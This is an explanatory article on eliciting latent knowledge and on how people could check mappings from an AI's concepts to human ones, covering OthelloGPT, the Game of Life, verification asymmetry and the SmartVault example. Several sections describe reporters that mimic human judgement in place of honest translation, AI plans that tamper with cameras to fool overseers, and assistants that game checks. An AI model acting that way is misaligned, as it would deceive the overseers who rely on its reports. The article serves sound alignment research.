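# Whether humans can check translations of an AI's concepts that they could not have produced

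## What it means to translate an AI's concepts into human ones

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts and relations that a person or machine uses to model the world. A chemist's ontology contains molecules and bonds, while a shopkeeper's contains customers, stock and prices, so the two can describe the same shop with few terms in common. An AI system that learns from data also develops an ontology, and ordinary training doesn't force it to match a human one. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correct translation between the two, which is a rule that matches each part of the AI's internal model to the corresponding human concept, if there is one.

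The problem matters because people state their goals and questions in human terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gave an early account of the problem, considering an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the old goal may no longer refer to anything. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) recast the problem for neural networks as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including what its evaluators cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, put the mapping between the AI's model and the human's at the core of the difficulty.

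AI assistants might one day propose a mapping from an AI's concepts to human ones, and people would then only need to tell a correct proposal from a wrong one. Whether they could do that for a mapping they would never have found themselves depends first on what a mapping is.

### How a trained model comes to have an ontology

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the data better. Engineers don't write concepts into the network. But when a hidden process produced the data, tracking that process is often a good way to predict what comes next, so training can produce a network that tracks it even though no one designed it to.

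The best-studied case is the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip the discs they enclose. Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", only to predict a legal next move. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes on its activations, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small function trained to predict some fact from the activations. Nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, recovered the colour of each square with about 98% accuracy, while linear probes, the simplest kind, reached only about 75%.

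In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the gap arose because OthelloGPT sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, not by colour. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose above 99%. They also checked that the network uses this internal board. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations let them flip a disc in the model's board without changing the move list. The predicted moves then fitted the altered position with 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. The result has held up in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features.

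How much this generalises is still in dispute, though *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a growing agreement on what the phrase "world model" should mean: an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process generated the data. A stricter definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Take a world *w*, and let α(*w*) be the observations that reach the network. Let *f*₁ be the computation that turns those observations into an internal state, and let φ(*w*) be a simplified description of the world, such as the position of a robot on a floor plan. The internal state contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* with

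φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

So simplifying the world directly gives the same result as reading the simplification off the network. *g* has to be simple because, with no limit on it, the probe could compute the simplification itself, and its success would not show that the network had learned it. For the same reason, Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have read it straight from the input. Good predictions alone are not enough, since a program with a big enough lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe perfectly.

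### What a mapping consists of

The function *g* is already a kind of mapping from activations to a description that people understand. Christiano and colleagues develop the idea with a story about a vault that holds a diamond. A neural network called the predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that correctly foresees the misleading picture must carry some trace of the tampering inside it, because the tampering produces the picture. A second component, the reporter, answers people's questions by reading the predictor's internal state.

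To make the problem concrete, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models both the human and the predictor as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. The human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may instead have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A short function can then map the predictor's variables to the human one. It finds the points that contain the diamond, looks up which of the human options those coordinates fall under, and sets the human variable to that option. A full mapping has one such function for each human variable, computed from some of the predictor's variables.

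A reporter that works this way, by mapping the predictor's internal state to human concepts, is called a direct translator. The worry is that training could instead produce a human simulator, which answers by working out what a human would conclude from the visible evidence. The two give the same answers wherever people can see what is happening, so training on human answers may not separate them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both terms in the original sense. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prefer "evaluation simulator" to "human simulator" because the grader need not be a person.

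The existence of the right functions is less obvious than the diamond example suggests. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the functions should do, or even why one should expect to find them. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translator can in effect go from the predictor's model to reality, and from reality to the human's model.

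A theorem supports part of that intuition. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make identical predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. They show when the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variables the second agent uses to explain how the parts of the observations are related. For this to be guaranteed, the first agent's variable must meet two conditions. Any one part of the observations must be enough to determine it, and once its value is known, the parts must carry no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Each large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the motions in one chunk carry no information about those in the next. The guarantee tolerates small errors in either condition.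 If "diamond" resembles temperature in this respect, a mapping to it exists. However, the theorem does not provide a way to recognize that mapping, and many distributions contain no variable that meets both conditions.

### The Game of Life as a test case

The example with diamonds and cameras is vague in many ways, so Christiano and colleagues' appendix adds an example that one could program. It is set in John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

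The predictor in this example has learned those rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, cell by cell, and it discards every history that conflicts with the observations so far. The "humans" of the example have never seen a cell. They observe only the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and out of the way these counts shift they have built an ontology of objects:

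| Object | Size | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | Moves in a straight line along the grid |
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random |
| Stable | Varies | Still |

They also know some laws. Colliding objects become Active, and an Active object emits a D on about 2% of steps. If a D is at location (4, 10) at step 30, they can predict that it will be at (5, 11) at step 34. They could use these laws for generations without suspecting that cells exist.

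Under the correct mapping, a D is the pattern that enthusiasts of the game call a glider. It has five live cells, whose arrangement changes at every step and returns to its original shape after four, one cell further along the diagonal. The R-pentomino also has five live cells, but it grows into scattered debris and keeps changing for more than a thousand steps. A mapping that counted any five adjacent live cells as a D would therefore be wrong, though it would often give the right answer.

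The direct translator calculates the probability that a D is at some place and time by adding up the probabilities of all histories with the glider pattern there and then. The human simulator works out the counts each history would produce, estimates how confident a human who saw them would be that a D was there, and averages the results. Suppose the predictor gives 10% to histories with a real glider and 90% to histories in which unfamiliar machinery changes the counts exactly as a glider would. The direct translator gives 10%, while the human simulator gives close to 100%, because people who saw those counts would have no doubt that a D had gone by.

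The table's rows for "Active" and "Stable" are awkward because these are catch-all terms for counts that people find confusing, and it is hard to say which arrangements of cells they should match. There are also gaps in the opposite direction, when a question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the developers and the AI share one set of variables, and they leave open what an honest answer to such a question would be.

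### Kinds of mismatch

In the Game of Life example, the AI reasons at a lower level than people do. It reasons about small parts, while people reason about the wholes those parts make up. An AI that thinks in atoms would differ in the same way from people, who think in solid bodies and fluids. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for building examples but do not expect them to be typical. They say the translation would probably be relatively easy to identify in such a case.

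An AI's concepts can also be higher-level than human ones. For example, an AI might forecast social events decades ahead using principles about how ideas spread, without any reference to what individuals want or believe. Those principles have consequences for individuals, whom people care about, but the AI's model would contain no ready-made variable for individuals.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and might not seem like abstractions to a person at all. Habits of reasoning could be mixed with beliefs about particular things, or the model could rely on many correlations with no hierarchy. They cite large language models, in which researchers can recognise some internal structures but cannot recognise many others. They also consider it plausible that AI concepts will be mostly familiar,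 and say they do not know enough to be confident either way.

Evidence since then has given some support to the hopeful view. Wentworth and Lorell note that today's networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and that separately trained networks tend to arrive at similar representations. But some networks also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games, for concepts absent from human play. In one position where most strong players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the king's side, AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other wing. After studying such examples, four top grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) takes the experiment as a reason to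 coin new words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into old ones. A concept that no explanation could get across would be a harder case. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this an "alien concept". According to that paper, the whole attempt to interpret neural networks rests on the conjecture that such concepts are few or play no vital part in what a model does.

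### The hope that the right mapping would be obvious

If the mismatch is severe, and the model that predicts best does not use the concepts of diamonds or robbers, human science might need far too long to build such a model from scratch, even with AI help. Christiano and colleagues observe that people would not have to build it, because they would already have it and could watch it work. They compare the situation to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Civilisation might need tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules unaided, but people who had the code and could watch it produce the familiar world might find the true correspondence in a few years. Once they found it, their understanding might "click into place".

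The Game of Life shows why this is attractive. Once the count-watchers see a glider, they can explain D's size, direction and speed with three short rules that nobody chose with D in mind. The same rules begin to explain the other objects too: A is a two-by-two square that never changes, and B is a row of three that keeps flipping between upright and flat. Othello offers a small real example. An earlier team had missed the idea of "mine and yours", which takes only three words to state and immediately explained why the linear probes had failed. But Nanda and colleagues could replay every game and compare their reading with the true board. Nobody can make that comparison for a diamond that has vanished behind a doctored camera.

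Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence, for any model they might be given. The possibility that people would easily recognise it is not enough for them. The procedure could be too slow to use in practice, as long as there is good reason to think that a team with enough time could carry it out. They likewise ask researchers who interpret neural networks, by hand or with automated tools, how anyone decides which interpretation is correct. In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself. There are then many ways for a reporter to produce the structure its evaluators are looking for without finding it in the model.

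This gap is the main one to close for anyone who plans to let AI assistants propose the mapping. Researchers are already working on assistants that explain a model's concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a model that would teach people its own concepts through conversation, examples and quizzes. Researchers would then test whether those people can predict how a concept applies to new cases. This method works for a chess concept that the machine defines, because the machine's answer is correct by definition, but not for whether the diamond is in the room, because the machine's answer is what needs checking.

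Relying on the feeling of recognition is also risky. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if people could quickly recognise the true correspondence, their recognition might serve as the signal for training a reporter. Training would then favour whatever mapping people find convincing, whether or not it is true. This would give an advantage to the human simulator, whose answers are by construction the ones people would have reached themselves. Anyone who accepts a mapping because it seems obvious therefore needs a reason to think that a wrong one would have seemed less obvious.

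## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

One reason to expect people to notice a wrong mapping is that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. John D. Cook gives a standard example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible. But anyone given a proposed pair can check it in a split second by having a computer multiply the two numbers.

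Computer scientists study this gap through a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Formally, there is a checking program *V* such that the answer to a question *x* is "yes" if and only if some certificate *c* gives *V*(*x*, *c*) = 1. The length of *c* and the running time of *V* may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*. For the question of whether a sudoku has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. Someone without a certificate can try every candidate, but there are 2ⁿ candidates of *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the search while barely lengthening the check. Some problems in NP can be solved quickly without a certificate, and these make up the class P. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some problems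 have answers that are quick to check but that no method can find quickly.

The definition doesn't require a certificate when the answer is no. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a large sudoku has none. Mappings have a similar asymmetry, because one false answer shows that a mapping is wrong, while the claim that it is correct covers every situation the predictor might encounter.

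### The program that halts

John Wentworth, co-author of the theorem on natural latents, objects that NP is a biased sample. By definition, its problems have solutions that are easy to check, so it shows only that checking is easier than finding among such problems. His counterexample is writing a program that halts (eventually stops). This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine whether every given program halts. Suppose a method *M* could. Then a programmer could write a program *G* that takes a program's code, uses *M* to predict whether that program halts when given its own code as input, and does the opposite of the prediction. Given its own code, *G* would halt exactly when *M* predicted that it would not, so *M* can't exist.

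Paul Christiano, first author of "Eliciting latent knowledge", replied that the example only shows that borderline cases can be hard to judge, and that a pile of sand would have shown the same thing. Anyone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer would need precise instruments and a philosophical view on what "tall" means to judge it, but they can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a customer might receive a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. They can send it back and ask for one that is easier to judge.

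Another commenter pointed out that people never need a method that works for all programs, only one that works for the program in front of them. The example therefore matters only if some particular program is easier to write than to verify. Checking need never be harder than finding for someone who could have found the answer, because they can always ignore the certificate and solve the problem again. People checking translations they could not have produced do not have this option.

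Wentworth's main response was that the supplier may be an adversary who looks for cases that fool the customer, who then sees no reason to send them back. Christiano thought that even a well-hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found them fairly easy to recognise once the trick was explained. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice counterexamples to Christiano's claim even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking at areas where the truth eventually comes out, such as software that gets attacked, and asking whether some flaws take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. This doesn't settle a third participant's objection that confirming each flaw an assistant reports does not establish that none are left.

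Rejecting any answer one can't verify works well when there are many acceptable answers, as there are when asking for a program that obviously halts. But a mapping has to fit one particular predictor, and if the true correspondence is complicated, someone who insists on a simple one will reject every correct proposal. The policy is still safe, because it doesn't approve anything false, but it might leave people with no mapping at all.

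### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several recent papers extend the halting argument to AI safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One possible rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden action. Someone watching a program run will eventually see any violation, but a thousand steps without one don't show that the next step is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no finite rulebook can clear all the safe programs and no others if every clearance needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

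The theorem assumes that programs may run forever and use unlimited memory. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right must then spend almost the whole limit on some programs, about as long as it would take to run them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same distinction between open-ended domains, where no general method exists, and finite hardware, where one exists but is probably too slow in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects similar results for neural networks. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, for networks built from a common type of artificial neuron. It is harder still for one class of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Großmann notes that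 these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the broadest claim, proving that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general one covers every possible input and approves every aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in reasonable time. A procedure can have any two of these properties. Part of the proof depends on the strong assumption that two systems with identical outputs on every input can still differ in alignment. The paper supports this assumption with weaker evidence, including game-playing agents that behaved alike in training but differently in new settings, and so did not have identical outputs on every input.

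None of this rules out Christiano's policy. Agarwal shows that checking becomes possible again if the checker can reject some good systems. Pérez-Acle likewise shows that a gatekeeper may be able to use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, leaving the programs in between undecided. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle came from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, not from typical ones. How far the theorems apply to a proposed mapping therefore depends a good deal on whether anything has shaped the mapping to get past the people checking it.

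### Refrigerators and contracted code

The theorems assume a precise rule to check against, which Wentworth's later examples mostly lack. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that his disagreements with Christiano about AI come largely from Christiano thinking that solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth expects that if he closely studied any object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would find flaws that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers gain little by fixing such flaws. He predicts that alignment research done by AI would be bad in similarly unobvious ways.

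In another of his cases, a contractor delivers a large chunk of C code, and the client wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving such properties, but specifying them in a tool's language can take as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the tool's assumptions. He also imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are correct.

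Some replies accepted the examples but denied that they had much to do with complexity theory. Nobody can write down a function that scores refrigerators by a person's long-term values, they argued. With such a function, choosing a refrigerator would be easy, because one could score them all and take the best. The problem is therefore the lack of a criterion, which more computing power would not supply. Others replied that the claim was only that checking is easier than building, not that it is easy. On this view, hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the claim only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them. One commenter could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

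Wentworth answered with the example of desks and chairs. A chair can pass every obvious test and still give its owner a sore neck hours later, and working out why takes some effort. Buyers can easily get the properties they can easily check, but other properties matter to them too. For AI, he thinks one hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it. One of his candidates is whether an AI's notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases the way ours does, which is a question about how its concepts map to ours.

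Christiano didn't reply there, but the two had argued directly in 2022, in the comments on *link a minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about using AI systems to do alignment research. Christiano thought that recognising good work was far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and that alignment research lay somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that the fields where good work is easy to recognise are the ones that already have robust formulations of their concepts, which alignment lacks. Christiano countered that people can also recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can invent one. In his view, Wentworth had shown that recognising good work is not trivial, but not that it is as hard as producing it.

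A third commenter offered AES, a widely used encryption standard, as a less clear case. Cryptographers had to learn which attacks a good cipher must withstand before they could recognise one, and the commenter guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring it. Checking looks less easy relative to finding once the effort of learning how to check is included. And for people faced with an AI's ontology, checking a mapping could take a thousandth of the effort of finding it and still be more than they can manage.

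### Searching for a glider

In the Game of Life example, the count-watchers are in a better position. Suppose someone gives them the rules for cells, and they want to know what a D is. They know it has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A three-by-three block has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, of which 126 have exactly five live cells. To test a pattern, they put it on an empty grid, run four steps and check whether the same pattern appears one cell further along a diagonal. Sixteen of the 126 pass. These are the four shapes a glider goes through, in each of the four diagonal directions.

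If they did not know how large a block to search, they would have to try larger blocks, and the number of candidates would grow much faster than the work of testing each one. A pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so a pattern that starts in a block of side *n* stays within a square of side *n* + 8 for the four steps, and testing it takes at most 4(*n* + 8)² cell updates.

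| Side of block | All patterns | Patterns with five live cells | Cell updates per test, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 126 | 484 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4,368 | 576 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 53,130 | 676 |
| 10 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 75,287,520 | 1,296 |

An assistant that handed over the right pattern could therefore save them an enormous search, without their having to trust it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei lists conditions that make a task suitable for guessing and checking, including agreement on what counts as a good solution and a check that is fast and tracks quality with little noise. The glider test meets all of these because the count-watchers had already agreed on what a D does and could observe it. Wei's example of the opposite is a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

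The test covers less than a full mapping, though. The watchers can't test a pattern against the catch-all "Active" because they have no description of it. For D, the test shows that a glider on an empty grid does what a D does. It doesn't establish whether they should apply the word to machinery that mimics a glider's counts, because the machinery also meets every criterion they can state in terms of counts.

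### A counterexample from an AI

In 2026, people checked a mathematical counterexample that they had long failed to find. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026, the AI system Claude Fable helped to find a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but is not reversible.

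Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in three lines. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third coordinate of the output, for instance, is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃,

and at the second point this comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should. Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was another matter. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have a degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while each of the three polynomials that make up a general map of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example.

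People can check a counterexample directly, without a separate proof. Most theorems need a long proof, and mathematicians increasingly write these in languages such as Lean or Isabelle so that a computer can check every step. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't establish the intended result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz addressed part of this problem in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They verified the new map in Isabelle and also proved that the entries of the formal Jacobian are the intended ones.

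Checking a formal statement means checking a translation from mathematicians' language into the computer's. This is manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on the definition of every term in it. Wentworth's refrigerator proof would fail at this step. So would a proof that a certain function of a network's activations tracks "the diamond is in the room", because there is no agreed definition of that phrase in terms of activations.

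*Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts fields into three groups by how people evaluate work in them. In the first, researchers only need a number to go up. The second, normal science, relies on experiments and formal methods. The third is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people think and argue but never get to see the answer. He expects automated work to be hardest to evaluate there. Checking a translation of an AI's concepts is partly normal science, because researchers can run experiments on the network. Deciding what a human word should cover in a situation that no human has imagined seems closer to conceptual research.

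### How much confidence a passed check gives

Most checks on a mapping will be less decisive than multiplying two primes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 of an assistant's proposed mappings is correct, and that a check passes 95% of correct mappings and 1% of wrong ones. Among 100,000 proposals, 95 of the 100 correct mappings and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones would pass. A mapping that passes therefore has about a 9% chance of being correct (95 / (95 + 999)). The check rejects 99% of wrong mappings, but wrong mappings are so much more common that most mappings that pass are still wrong.

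A second, independent check of the same quality would pass about 90 of the 95 correct mappings and 10 of the 999 wrong ones, which raises confidence to about 90%. If the second check passes exactly the same mappings as the first, confidence stays at 9%. Checks that all depend on human judgement may well overlap in this way, since a human simulator could pass each one for the same reason.

The 1% figure also depends on where the wrong mappings come from. Researchers might measure it on honest mistakes, but an assistant with access to the check can test its proposals in private and submit only those that pass. When people then run the check themselves, everything passes and they learn nothing. Training against the check has a larger effect, because it changes what the assistant proposes by reinforcing whatever passes, including any kind of error the check misses. If the share of wrong mappings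 that pass rose from 1% to 50%, with the other numbers unchanged, a pass would raise confidence to about 0.2%, barely above where it started.

Training also reinforces correct mappings, so the result depends on which kind is easier to produce. Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about this in their 2022 exchange. Wentworth asked readers to imagine every ten-page document that a reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal. He argued that far fewer would actually be good, because each additional complicated requirement shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. Another participant gave an example in which 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, so a promising proposal picked at random has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

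Christiano objected that the argument would apply just as much to human proposals, since it doesn't depend on how able the author is. He agreed that fooling people is easier when the evaluation is short, but he expected that doing good work would quickly become easier than fooling people in a long evaluation where well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth replied that people can often trust the process behind a human proposal, and that an AI might think so differently from us that it would find it easier to fake a readable line of reasoning than to actually reason that way.

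In experiments published in 2023 and cited by Großmann, Gao and colleagues measured what optimisation does to a simpler kind of check, a learned score used as a proxy for a better measure that takes more resources to use. As they optimised more strongly against the proxy, performance on the better measure first improved and then fell. They could see the turning point because they had the better measure to compare with. For a mapping, the equivalent of that better measure would be a record of what the predictor's internal states represent, which is what people wanted the mapping to provide.

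## How a translator can pass by predicting human answers

Nobody has a record of what a predictor's internal states represent, so researchers who train a translator have to score it against something else, most obviously the answers people give. A translator can score well by learning to predict those answers. Christiano and colleagues spent much of their work on ELK trying to rule this out.

The SmartVault, which holds the diamond, has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't work out how to use them together, so the owner leaves the controls to an AI. The predictor produces videos for possible action sequences. People judge some of these videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then tries many sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted judgement.

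The danger comes from the search, because a sequence of actions that stops a thief gets the same rating as one that lets the thief put a picture in front of the camera. Both lead to a video of a diamond on a pedestal. The owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues think is sensible, but they don't want people to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for plans to fool them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really in the room. If it answers "no", people can reject the plan without understanding the trick.

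To answer such questions, the reporter reuses the predictor's computations about what was happening. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. For example, they might put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough to see, and label what happened. They would then hope that the reporter also answers honestly about cleverer plans. This could work, since translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer.

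### What each reporter computes

Let *s* be the predictor's internal state once it has finished its reasoning. It includes the action sequence *a* and the whole video *v*, both the part already recorded and the part still to come. Let *t* be the correct mapping from the predictor's variables to the human ones. Let *h* be the reasoning that takes a person from *v* and *a* to beliefs about those same human variables. Finally, let *q* read the answer to a question off the human variables. The two reporters are then:

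- direct translator: *q*(*t*(*s*))
- human simulator: *q*(*h*(*v*, *a*))

The translator uses everything the predictor has computed. The simulator uses only *v* and *a*, not the rest of *s*, which includes any trace of the thief's picture.

The training labels come from people who saw *v* and *a*, so every label is *q*(*h*(*v*, *a*)). The simulator therefore reproduces every label, while the translator reproduces a label whenever the person was right.

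| What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked picture | A picture with its edge showing | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | A diamond | Safe | Gone | Safe |

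People try to keep cases like the last one out of the training data because they would label those cases wrongly. On the remaining cases, the two reporters have identical scores. Which reporter emerges then depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others that fit the data equally well.

If people mislabel some cases, the simulator scores better than the translator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 100,000 cases and a trick fools them in 20. The simulator copies the 20 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the translator answers those cases correctly and is marked wrong. Researchers could try to offset this by penalising a feature that simulators have more of. If training minimises the error rate plus λ times the penalty, the translator wins only when its penalty is lower by enough that λ times the difference is greater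 than 20/100,000, or 0.0002. If the labels were perfect, any lower penalty would be enough.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from labeling mistakes. Training could mark an answer as wrong only if people find it clearly worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out how a label might be mistaken, and people could drop any case that leaves them unsure. Researchers could also find the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter and relabel them more carefully. Christiano and colleagues find these remedies promising but worry more about the tie, because training could produce the simulator even if nobody made a mistake.

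### Looking for labels that only a translator would match

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a world where it would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's world must be coherent but needn't be likely, because the aim is a method that works however training shapes the predictor. A successful counterexample means that the method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work most of the time.

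The builder first tries to get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

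The breaker responds by proposing a better simulator. The observer would still understand the operator's trick if the operator explained it, so a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks for all hundred flaws. Doing this perfectly would take too much computation, but the reporter only needs to catch the tricks that the predictor catches, because the direct translator would get the other cases wrong too. The reporter then does as well in training as the direct translator. It fails later, when the AI exploits something that is missing from the human model altogether, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

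So the builder tries to expand what people know. AI assistants, perhaps trained through debates before a human judge, could speed up science until the operator knows about the transistors too. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest. The breaker replies that the predictor got its knowledge by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, and that there is no particular reason to think science, even automated science, could acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation to train than a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Within that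 limit, a reporter could simulate the best-informed person that automated science can produce and miss whatever that person would miss.

The builder's last idea is to skip science and search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People would then adopt the new model. This is called imitative generalisation. If it worked, people would know about as much as the predictor. But the builder assumes that the search would add the concept of transistors to the human model and keep the concepts of diamonds and robbers. In the worst case, the best model has no variables for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it could predict the video but still couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room.

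This is the ontology mismatch that makes a mapping necessary, and better labels can't resolve it because people would need the mapping to produce those labels. The earlier ideas reduce the number of tricks that would go unreported. But the search procedure selects whatever gives the best-looking video, and the remaining tricks look good even to the best-informed observer.

### Penalising the simulator for how it works

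Even if the two reporters give the same answers in training, researchers might be able to tell them apart by their inner workings. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while a direct translator needs only the functions that pick out each human concept. A reporter that answers a single question needs very few of these functions. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator.

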